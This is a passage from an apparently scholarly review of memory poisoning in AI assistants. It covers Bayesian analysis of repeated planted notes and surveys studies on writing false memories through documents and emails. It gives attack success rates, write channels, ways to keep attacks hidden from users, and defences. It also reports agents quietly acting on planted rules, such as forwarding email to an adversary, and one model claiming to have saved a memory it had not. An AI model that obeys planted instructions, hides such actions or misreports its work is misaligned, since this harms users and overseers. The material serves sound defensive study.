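The protein task also relies on an assumption that Filbry and colleagues state with their version of Bayes' rule. Pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplication only if each is independent of the others once the truth of the claim is fixed. Separate measurements usually meet this condition, but notes that all derive from the same web page don't.

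Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, that Norvane is the best firm for Ana. It then reads five notes in favour, one per session. Each note, taken alone, is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the notes are independent, each multiplies the odds by 3, and all five raise them to 243 to 19, or about 93%. If all five repeat one page, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

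| Notes read | Credence if each counts as new evidence | Credence if all count as one source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 14% |
| 4 | 81% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 14% |

Every step in the middle column applies the same modest ratio, and a reviewer who checked any single step would find nothing wrong. The error is treating the second note as new evidence. To catch this, the assistant needs the note's provenance, a record of where the entry came from and who vouched for it. Many memory stores keep little of this information. In Ana's case, the memory manager's first note about Norvane left out the web page, so its second note looked like further evidence when it was only a consequence of the first.

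Philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem. Sinan Dogramaci discusses a man, Joe, who formed a belief irrationally and then forgot how he formed it. If the belief now counts as rational, Joe has laundered it, as the mafia launders money. Dogramaci presents this as one side of a dilemma. It feels wrong to excuse Joe because he forgot, but he can't examine a basis he doesn't remember. An assistant is in Joe's position at the start of every session. It finds an entry in its own store, with no sign that the entry came from a hostile web page, and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

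The assistant could still suspect that the notes share an origin, and even a slight suspicion would greatly lower its credence. Suppose a note has a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. Suppose also that the assistant sees a 10% chance that all five notes come from a single source, so that they appear together or not at all. Its credence after five notes is then about 25%, rather than 93%. Even a 1% suspicion lowers it to about 65%. Five independent notes would rarely all appear by chance, especially if the claim is false, so their agreement is evidence of a common source. Different chances would change these figures, but the suspicion would still lower the credence. A careful reasoner with a poor store could therefore protect itself to some extent if it asks whether its notes might be copies.

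### Being deceived is different from being incoherent

The Dutch-book part of the view faces a serious difficulty, because planted notes can mislead even an assistant that updates correctly. Such an assistant moves from 0.30 to 0.40 if the favourable note comes and to 0.20 otherwise. It satisfies P_Y = Q_Y exactly, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from its updating alone. But if an adversary writes the note, the assistant still moves to 0.40, and five such notes, taken as independent, would carry it to about 0.80. It updates correctly on false evidence because it has no way to know that the evidence is false.

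This can happen because the average in the definition of Q_Y covers the observations that the model expects to see, and an adversary who controls the observations can choose others. The adversary knows that the assistant's belief will next move up, even though the assistant considers a move down equally likely.

A bookmaker with that knowledge can beat even a perfectly coherent bettor. He pays the assistant 30 cents for a ticket worth €1 if Norvane is genuine, waits for the planted note to arrive, and sells the ticket back for 40 cents. His profit of 10 cents is certain, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in the assistant's reasoning, since anyone can lose to an opponent with inside information. Lewis's argument works only because his bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Briggs argues that the philosophically important question is whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence, not whether its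 bets are made at one time or several. The book against the coherent assistant reveals no incoherence, because it depends on facts that the assistant lacked.

The adversaries in the documented attacks all had inside information of this kind. The one that Pulipaka and colleagues describe chooses the outside document, so it knows in advance what the assistant will read. Such an adversary doesn't need its victim's beliefs to be incoherent. Coherence is also not much of a safeguard. As Andrews and Sarkar remark, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

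A test of coherence over time can also miss overreaction to evidence, the trait that would help an adversary most. Suppose the assistant moves to 0.55 when a favourable note comes and to 0.05 when none does. Both moves are too large, but the average is still 0.30, so P_Y = Q_Y holds and D is zero. An adversary who can supply the note moves this assistant by 25 points, compared with 10 for one that updates correctly. Steering depends on how far the assistant moves on the evidence that the adversary controls, and P_Y = Q_Y doesn't limit that.

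### Forgetting, drugs and Shangri-La

There is also an objection to the rules themselves. In 1991 William Talbott pointed out that ordinary forgetting breaks them. A woman eating spaghetti is certain of what she is having for dinner. She knows that in a year she will have forgotten this evening, and that her credence that she ate spaghetti will then be roughly the proportion of evenings on which she eats it. Conditionalization never allows a certainty to fade, and reflection would require her to lower her confidence now, while she is still eating, but it is hard to find anything irrational in her.

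The same year, David Christensen imagined someone who expects to take a drug that will make her confident she can fly. Under Reflection, she should treat that future confidence as a reason to believe today that she can fly, which is obviously wrong. A bookmaker who took bets from her before and after the drug could guarantee a profit, but the drug would be at fault, not her present doubts.

Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example comes closest to planted memories. A traveller will go to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads, and by the sea if it lands tails. If he goes by sea, his memory of the journey will be replaced at the gate with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller is certain of this on the mountain road, and his memory is not altered at the gate. Yet once inside, he should be only 50% confident that the coin landed heads, because he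 would remember the mountains either way. The possibility of a planted memory is enough to make him give up a justified certainty, even though he has forgotten nothing and learned nothing surprising.

An assistant is in much the same position if outsiders can write to its memory store. Even an entry that the user really did dictate deserves less trust if a hostile web page could have produced an identical one. The assistant would be right to lower its confidence for this reason, even though doing so would violate conditionalization.

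Simon Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that reflection fails as a general requirement of rationality, because beliefs can shift through forgetting, manipulation or misinformation. Many philosophers therefore restrict the principle to cases where a person gains information. The restricted principle doesn't apply to sessions in which an adversary is at work. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges that most of his critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement, and he defends a version of the principle with an argument that doesn't rely on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the original principle for favourable changes such as learning and supplements it to cover unfavourable ones such as forgetting.

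Some of the Dutch-book arguments have held up better than others. Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) finds that the argument for reflection depends on dubious assumptions about the bettor's infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who conditionalizes but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while someone who follows any other updating rule still does. Mahtani argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The arguments for the basic laws of probability pass this test and the argument for reflection fails it, but she leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization passes.

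For an assistant, this means that the cause of a gap between P_Y and Q_Y needs to be understood before anyone tries to close it. If the assistant expects its credence to be 0.45 next week because it overreacts to favourable notes, or because it expects someone to feed it false ones, the remedy is to change how it handles notes. Raising today's credence to 0.45 would also close the gap, but it would move the assistant towards the belief the adversary wants before he had planted anything. Reason and colleagues say that making a model's objective consistent in this way removes inconsistency but does not correct inaccuracy.

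### What the view still predicts

These objections defeat the claim that planted memories work like a Dutch book. An adversary can steer a coherent assistant, and incoherence wouldn't always make one easier to steer. The tests of language models do show a weakness, in that the models' beliefs fail to fit together across sessions, but no one has shown that an adversary could use it to install a belief of his choice.

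The part of the view about lost provenance still holds, because it does not depend on reflection or on a bookmaker. It assumes only that the store drops the origin of its notes and that the assistant treats notes without an origin as separate evidence. An assistant can then weigh each entry sensibly and still arrive at 93%, where a reader with the whole record would arrive at 14%. This version of the view makes predictions that experiments could check.

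The view's simplest prediction is that five notes from one page should move an assistant far more when they don't name the page than when each of them does. If labelled and unlabelled notes moved it equally, the view would need revising, because either the assistant would be ignoring the labels or repetition would be working in some other way, such as through simple familiarity. Other experiments have measured how far accumulated text shifts a model's answers at all, which is a separate question.

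On this view, spreading planted notes out over time should help the adversary only if the store drops their sources, because then no single session contains both the notes and the page they came from. If the store keeps every source, the same five notes should have the same effect whether they arrive over five weeks or in one afternoon. An attack that splits its content into fragments that look harmless separately would also benefit from the loss of sources. Since models become much more consistent when they see related questions together, a simple periodic review that puts all the notes on one subject side by side, with their sources, should undo some of the drift.

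Better reasoning alone should give only limited protection. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly but treats five notes as independent will reach 93% confidence more reliably than a careless model. Considering whether the notes could be copies would help more, but the model can only guess if nothing in the memory store records whether they are.

Source checks should help against repetition but do little against a single convincing lie. Labels can keep the assistant's confidence at 14%, but if the page is fake, even the rise from 5% to 14% was a mistake. An adversary who runs five websites can supply five notes with different, accurate labels, and the assistant will count them as independent unless someone finds out who owns the sites. Labels would help more against the companies that Microsoft caught promoting themselves, because an entry that calls a firm trustworthy loses most of its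 weight once its label identifies that firm as the source.

Provenance also determines what an assistant can do after it discovers the deception. Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, argues that people whose epistemic position has worsened, for instance through memory loss, should return to their earlier credences. For Ana's assistant, that would mean going back to 5%. If each note records the page it came from, the system can delete the five from the hostile page and keep everything else. Otherwise, it has to restore a copy of the store from before the first note, if one exists and anyone knows when that note was written, and Ana loses anything true she has told it since.

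## The view that planted memories are prompt injection that outlasts the session

Many security researchers also want assistants to record where their memories come from, but they reach that conclusion without a theory of belief. They think the fault occurs when a system stores a stranger's text and later reads it back as if the user had vouched for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this fault as a promotion, in which an entry that should be labeled untrusted becomes part of the agent's trusted state, and the agent acts in a later session on permission that no person gave.

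In Ana's case, whoever wrote the Lisbon guide could reasonably supply facts about Lisbon but had no authority to say which booking firm Ana was considering. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, similarly distinguish the authority to supply information from the authority to set rules for an agent's later behaviour. A system that enforced this distinction would have kept Norvane out of Ana's profile, regardless of how well the assistant reasoned about evidence.

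### From one session to many

In early prompt injection, users typed text that overrode an application's instructions, and mostly affected their own sessions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider puts such text in a web page or email that the application retrieves. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools.

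They had already warned that an attack could persist across sessions if the model copied the hostile text into its memory, and that it could spread if several applications shared one memory store. When ChatGPT gained a memory a year later, Embrace The Red attributed false entries in that memory to indirect prompt injection.

*Bad Memory* (2026) treats a memory file as another place where a prompt injection can be stored. Its experiments begin with the hostile text already in the file and do not examine how it got there. Trusting such a file is reasonable while only the user can write to it, but not once outside sources can too.

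### 700 attempts to plant a memory

The most detailed evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. Five hundred of the false memories concerned behaviour, such as an invented brand preference, political opinion or criminal conviction, and the other 200 concerned actions, such as sending every backup to an outside server. In each trial, the user gave the assistant a document and asked an ordinary question about it. The document also contained attack text, which the researchers had refined by automated search so that the same text could be used to plant any false memory.

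They tested six models, each with a memory tool and with a separate memory manager. A write counted as a success only if the stored entry had the meaning the adversary intended. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, memory manager | Action, memory tool | Action, memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
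| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

The near-perfect scores against the GPT models depended on the refined attack text. A simpler attack from earlier work, disguised as a user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time against those models and never against Claude with its memory tool. But it planted 62% to 79% of the behaviour memories in the other three models when they had a memory tool.

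When Claude saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request and that it would not comply. In the same situation, the other models usually just answered the question, so the user didn't learn about the attack.

Attacks on the manager needed an extra step. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it could store the false claim only if the claim appeared in the answer. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five managers, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24% to 64%. Their main experiment used the most permissive of the five, so a stricter one would probably have lowered the manager figures in the table.

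### From a stored memory to a changed answer

For the later stages, the researchers put 400 of the false memories into stores alongside harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
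|---|---|---|
| Behaviour memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour memory used, once in context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action memory used, once in context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A planted memory works best when it resembles something the model should take into account, such as a dietary restriction or a company's filing procedure. The model can then follow it while still doing what the user asked. The model usually ignores a planted memory that has nothing to do with the request.

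The gap in retrieval also depends on the search method. Similarity search returned the planted action memories for at least 98% of unrelated requests, because it always returned a fixed number of entries, even if they matched poorly. With behaviour memories, reducing the number of entries returned from 15 to 5 lowered retrieval for unrelated requests from roughly 40% to about 4%.

These tests used the same planted memories for every model, including memories that a model would rarely have accepted from a document. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 60% of action memories on related requests but had stored only 6.5% of them. The study's abstract highlights the 99.8% write rate and the 60–89% rate of use, but neither is the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

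Pulipaka and colleagues calculated that chance separately for five of the models, leaving out DeepSeek, and followed only the memories that each attack had actually planted. On related requests, behaviour attacks succeeded from start to finish 41% of the time on GPT-5.4, 52% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58% on GPT-5.5, 69% on Kimi and 74% on Gemini. Claude's figure is the product of a 72% write rate, an 87.5% retrieval rate and an 82.5% use rate. Action attacks succeeded 3% of the time on Claude and 60% to 66% on the other four models. On unrelated requests, behaviour attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on any model, and action attacks at most 5%.

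This calculation uses write rates similar to those for the memory-tool design, so a product whose memory manager stores less would have lower totals. The results are still high for an adversary who only has to supply one document.

The researchers also tried attacks on the public websites of four assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes said it could not form memories, and sometimes claimed to have saved one that did not appear in its list. These figures cover only the write stage. All of the attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so they measure how well a successful attack carries over to a real product, not how often a new one would succeed.

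### Swapping one provider's setup for another's

Each provider's own software determines the system prompt, the memory tool, where memories appear and how an uploaded document reaches the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated the setups of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran each company's model in all three. The table shows the percentage of 100 planted memories, half behaviour and half action, that each combination of model and setup stored.

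| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 accepted 97% of planted memories in the setup modelled on its own product and almost none in the other two, so the rate evidently depends on the setup as well as the model. One likely reason is that the OpenAI-style setup presents an uploaded document as plain text with no visible wrapper, which makes it hard to distinguish from the user's own words. The Anthropic-style setup puts documents inside labelled tags and warns that stored memories may be malicious.

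This is roughly what the prompt-injection view predicts, since the result changes with the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. However, the swap changed the whole setup at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the labels. The researchers also reconstructed the setups largely from leaked system prompts. Those leaks included no memory tool for Gemini, so they substituted a simple one.

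The model still made a difference. In the OpenAI-style setup, Claude stored 56% of the action memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. Claude's overall advantage over Gemini was 44 percentage points when each ran in its own setup and 21 points when both ran in the OpenAI-style setup, so about half of it disappeared.

### Four ways into memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe more generally where the boundary fails. They identify four channels through which agents write to memory and nine weaknesses that make them exploitable. Two weaknesses affect all of the first three channels: all sources share one context, and nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and its storage. The table shows the other seven.

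| Channel | What starts the write | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text asking the agent to save something | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt | The rule is vague, and the model loses track of sources |
| Compaction, or summarising past text | A full context window or the end of a session | The summary ignores sources, the model loses track of them, and an outsider can influence when the summary happens |
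| Turning experience into a procedure | A task that the agent has completed | Nothing checks the new procedure, and repeated use can entrench a bad step |

The last channel matters because some agents write reusable procedures for themselves after finishing a task. If a procedure contains a hostile step, the agent will repeat that step whenever it does similar work. An agent that refines its procedures may treat each error-free run as evidence that the step belongs.

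To measure the danger, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, 50.46% of the attacks planted a memory, and 41.05% of the planted memories affected a later session. The averages hide a large difference between the agents:

| Agent | Attacks that planted a memory | Planted memories with a later effect |
|---|---|---|
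| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily, summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters, and loads stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make an agent's memory more useful also make it easier to poison. The results may not carry over to other models, though, and in some tests the hostile text arrived in a labelled block rather than through the agent's own tools.

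### One email, with no second chance

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a harder attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. The adversary could send a single email to someone with a personal agent, but could not see how the agent responded or try again. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to store a false fact or preference, say nothing that would alert the user, and then act on the memory in a later session. The researchers used a real mail server and mixed the hostile email with harmless ones. They trained a separate model to write the hostile emails, using a simulated agent for practice.

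Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases, of which they kept 56 for the final test. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, without the user present, the complete attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple hand-written injections never succeeded against either agent.

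Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw's store, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. This selection favours the attack at its last stage, so the results are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary false memory would influence an agent.

The attack was harder to keep secret when users asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The complete attack then succeeded in only 1.8% to 23.2% of cases, depending on the agent and model. But OpenClaw still stored 67.9% of the false memories, so the request gave users a better chance of noticing the problem without keeping most of the false memories out of the store.

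Wang and colleagues later built a benchmark of 288 cases to test how easily the resulting harm could go unnoticed. In one case, an imported note leads an agent to adopt a rule about whom to name as the recipient in expense summaries. The note is gone by the next session, but the agent writes a complete, orderly summary that names the wrong company. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules retained from outside content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of episodes on average, the agent followed the adversary's rule, finished the user's task and showed no sign of malfunction. These percentages include only cases in which the agent had already stored the rule, and the first session made storage more likely by explicitly asking the agent to adopt a working convention.

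### Statements that contain no instruction

Prompt injection, as Greshake and colleagues described it, depends on a model mistaking data for instructions. But a web page can state something false, such as that a fraudulent address is the official place to reset a password. An agent that saves this as a useful fact has believed a false claim, but it hasn't mistaken data for instructions. This counts against the idea that memory poisoning is just longer-lasting prompt injection.

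Dash and colleagues raise the objection themselves, calling memory poisoning fundamentally different from prompt injection. Their benchmark includes false statements written to look like ordinary facts worth keeping. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of them, while Hermes stored 64.50%. After the later stages, about 0.5% of these attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. The best of the four prompt injection detectors they tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those without.

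Defenders of the view can reply that instructions still account for much of the attack's success. Pulipaka and colleagues varied the wording of their attack and found that GPT-5.4 stored 97.5% of false memories when the document included an explicit request to save them, but 8.3% when it mentioned the same claims indirectly. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 95.8% and 3.3%. However, the Hermes results show that an agent with a permissive memory policy will store many false statements without such a request.

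A better reply is that the system makes the same mistake whether it later treats a stranger's order or a stranger's false fact as something the user or developer had approved. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend keeping outside content separate from the user's own input when the agent decides what to save, and recording where each entry came from. A system could then give less weight to entries from unknown websites or ignore them.

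This reply works well for claims about the user. A web page is never good evidence that Ana prefers Norvane, so the system can refuse to store that claim until she confirms it. The reply works less well for claims about the world, because people use assistants partly to learn about the world from web pages. A rule against saving anything from outside would stop the assistant from remembering a train timetable, and labelling an entry doesn't make it true. The view can therefore explain why an assistant shouldn't treat a stranger's claim as settled, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether the claim is true.

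### What the view predicts

If the fault lies in the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, a single exposure should be enough. The studies here support this, since each planted its memories through a single document, message or email, and many of the attacks then affected later sessions. An adversary may still gain from repeated attempts, even if no entry makes the next more convincing, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

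The view also implies that changes to the surrounding system should often matter more than improvements in the model's reasoning. The difference between OpenClaw and Hermes fits this prediction, and so does GPT-5.5's fall from 97% to 3%. But Claude resisted action memories even in an unfavourable setup, which shows that the model's training matters too.

Tracking which text is trusted should largely solve the problem. The system would label outside text when it arrives and keep that label through every summary and merge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that untrusted content should not be able to trigger a sensitive action, such as a payment, without a separate permission check. That check would protect Ana's money even if the assistant had come to regard Norvane as her usual firm, because the system would verify whether she had authorised the payment.

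Labels alone offer less protection if the model has to choose to respect them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, markers around outside text stopped nearly all writes on four models but left most of the behaviour attacks working on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. A fair test of the view would enforce the labels in software and measure both what the assistant says and what it does. If accurately labelled entries could no longer trigger payments but still changed the assistant's answers about which firm to trust, the view's remedy would prevent unauthorised actions but not false beliefs.

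## The view that the danger is overstated

The first two views rest on the premise that planted memories work, but sceptics question how often they do. They accept that a hostile page can put a false note into an assistant's memory. But they argue that published success rates come from conditions that favour the attacker, and that a model can read a false note without acting on it. They also point out that nearly all known attacks come from researchers. Google took a similar position in 2025, when it rated the likelihood and impact of Rehberger's attack on Gemini as low.

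### Attacks on an empty memory

The sceptics' main example is MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user of a shared agent plants false records just by asking it questions. Its designers reported planting records more than 95% of the time and, on most of their datasets, changing later answers more than 70% of the time. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these figures depended on a nearly empty memory. They repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker tries to make the agent treat one patient's number as another's, so that a doctor who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data.

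In the initial set-up, the memory started empty, the adversary sent two poisoned queries, and the agent retrieved up to three past records for each new question. The researchers then put six genuine records into the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, and later let the agent retrieve more records per question. The last two columns show how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

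| Genuine records in memory | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to stop most of the attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, they mainly crowded the poisoned records out of the three retrieved. Llama still accepted nearly all the poisoned instructions but followed the correct examples beside them. Retrieving more records let the poisoned ones back in. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with a provable guarantee, formally describes the same dilution effect.

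Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder on a real hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment is too limited to support that. Genuine records protect the agent when they match the question well enough to be retrieved instead of planted ones, and millions of records about other patients may not match that well. The study also used one pair of patients and two small models, and its agent searched by counting differences in spelling, whereas many memory systems search by meaning.

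Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested attacks on a much fuller memory. They loaded 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the test questions, and ran seven attacks on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. The six earlier attacks, some of which they had adapted, succeeded from start to finish in 19% to 54% of cases on average.

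One of the six was GhostWriter, which plants memories through email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), which introduced it, dismissed earlier attacks as impractical because the adversary needed access to the agent or its memory. The paper reported that agents stored about 98% of GhostWriter's planted memories and that about 60% took effect. In the new test, agents stored 42% and the whole attack succeeded 32% of the time. Zang and colleagues had little reason to get the best out of GhostWriter, since they were comparing it with their own attack, but a sceptic would expect an attack to do worse when people other than its designers test it.

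Their own attack, which they tuned on copies of the whole memory system, succeeded 73% of the time against the same 1,000 entries. Dilution therefore weakens crude attacks more than careful ones. An adversary can succeed with far fewer memories than the genuine ones if theirs rank higher for the right question. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), 360 false memories made up 1.2% of a store, yet a false memory ranked first for each of the 120 test questions. The usefulness score of the retrieved memories fell from 0.85 to 0.30.

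### Why the stages have to be multiplied

If assistants store 90% of planted memories, retrieve half of those and act on 30% of the ones they retrieve, the attack succeeds 13.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135). Researchers who measure only storage could still truthfully report a success rate of 90%.

The sum works only if each rate describes the cases that survived the stage before:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

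Researchers often measure the stages of an attack separately, but the stages can affect each other. Zang and colleagues found that rewording four earlier attacks to make them easier to retrieve cut the share that agents stored from 59% to 47%. Storage also altered the wording, which cut retrieval from 93% to 78%. Multiplying the best figure for each stage would therefore give a success rate for an attack that nobody has built.

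Multiplying the rates can also give too low an answer. The strongest attack in the same study had a write rate of 76.1% and a retrieval rate of 94.2%. Even if the agent used every retrieved memory, the product would be 71.7%, below the 73.4% the researchers observed. This happened because they measured retrieval over all attempts, including those in which the false claim had already been lost. The attempts that kept the claim were evidently easier to retrieve than the average.

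A planted memory can also take effect at more than one later request. In the 13.5% example, a stored memory has a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) of taking effect at each relevant request. If ten such requests were independent, the memory would take effect at least once 80% of the time, and the whole attack would succeed 72% of the time. The requests wouldn't be fully independent, because a model that ignores a memory once will probably ignore it again. Still, 13.5% is the chance of success at a single later request, and the chance over many requests may be considerably higher.

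### Retrieved but not acted on

The widest gap between retrieving a false memory and using it comes from a student project for a university course, so this result deserves less weight than one from a full study. The students trained one model to write false memories about a user's finances, such as the wrong rent, and inserted them directly into the memory store of an assistant built on a small model. The assistant retrieved the false memory in 96.5% of 600 trials but gave the false figure in only 8.8%.

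The assistant's access to account records explains only part of the result. The attack succeeded in 6.8% of trials in which the assistant saw some of those records and in 10.7% of trials in which it saw none. The assistant also had a user profile and genuine memories to compare with the false one. In a separate test with 18 trials per setting, false memories changed five answers when the assistant could choose whether to consult its tools and one when it had to consult them.

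Other experiments found much less resistance. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories moved their answers towards the adversary's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Zang and colleagues' averages imply that once an agent had stored the false claim intact, the attack succeeded roughly 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack. Most failures in their tests came at the write stage, the reverse of what the students found.

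Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, set out to measure separately whether models store a planted instruction and whether they act on it, using 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked an agent to look up company compliance rules and save them. One of the documents was a fake memo that required copies of all outgoing email to go to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft of a project update. The attack counted as successful if the agent sent an email to the adversary. Most models had 10 runs, and four had 40.

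One of the sceptics' better arguments came from an earlier version of the study, which reported that leading models stored the rule but rarely acted on it. Leong has since withdrawn that claim. A bug had made the memory tool save only a label, so the models had no rule to act on. GPT-5.1 leaked email in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. In the corrected experiment, seven models leaked in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more leaked in some runs.

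The other eleven never leaked. Seven of these kept the forwarding rule out of memory altogether or mentioned the address only in a security warning, and a content filter cut off an eighth before it could save anything. The remaining three, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually stored the address but leaked nothing in 40 runs each. This looked like resistance until Leong noticed that they had sent almost no email to anyone. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied nothing to put in it. When a follow-up supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, the results changed:

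| Model | Leaks when asked for a draft | Leaks when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

For the last two models, all 11 leaks came from the 17 runs in which the memory held the plain rule, and none from the 23 runs in which it held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no record of the address. The comparison can't prove that the wording caused the difference, but it suggests that a model's caution when it saves a note can still protect later user sessions.

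These rates don't show how often such an attack would work in an office, because the user had told the agent to save whatever rules it found, and the collection held only three documents, two of them hostile. But the corrected results remove the evidence that leading models can be relied on not to follow a bad instruction they have stored.

Some of Leong's other results give the sceptics some support. Three leading models, asked to judge the fake memo, flagged it all 50 times and raised no false alarms over ten harmless documents, while two much smaller models never flagged it. Adding a line to the system prompt that forbade acting on email rules from memory also stopped the attack in all 50 runs with GPT-5.1, but in none with GPT-4.1-mini. A product with a capable model and a suitable check might block many simple attacks. However, the judging models were tested on only one hostile document,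 and they might miss a less obvious one.

### Few known attackers

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, told IT Pro that researchers, not criminals, were still doing most of the memory poisoning, which he thought gave organisations time to prepare. Richard Werner of the security company TrendAI added that an attacker generally needs influence over a data source the agent trusts, so familiar measures such as access controls still help. Idan Habler of Cisco is more worried. He told Help Net Security that one poisoned entry can pass between users and agents that share context, though his main example was the Claude Code flaw Anthropic had already fixed.

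The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that the danger is overstated than it seems. As Kasabji also pointed out, the attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to find. A user who gets a slightly worse recommendation has little reason to report it. At least one kind of use is well documented, since Microsoft caught 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in customers' assistants.

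Those companies show why a low success rate may not matter much to an adversary. Once a button is on a web page, another attempt takes its owner almost no extra effort or money. If 100,000 people click it and 1% of their assistants go on to favour the company, that makes 1,000 biased assistants. A criminal who wants one particular finance director to pay a false invoice can't make up for a 1% chance by targeting more people, so the sceptics' case is stronger there.

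Sceptics could also argue that users can inspect the memories an assistant has saved and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft explains how to do this in Copilot, but warns in the same post that people who suspect a problem may not know how to check for it or fix it. Deleting one entry may also not be enough. In a separate experiment by Leong, four of the nine openly available models tested saved the fake memo under more than one name in nearly every run without defences. One of the four stored the adversary's address separately from the rule, so deleting the rule would have left the address in memory.

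### Full memories and facts that can be checked

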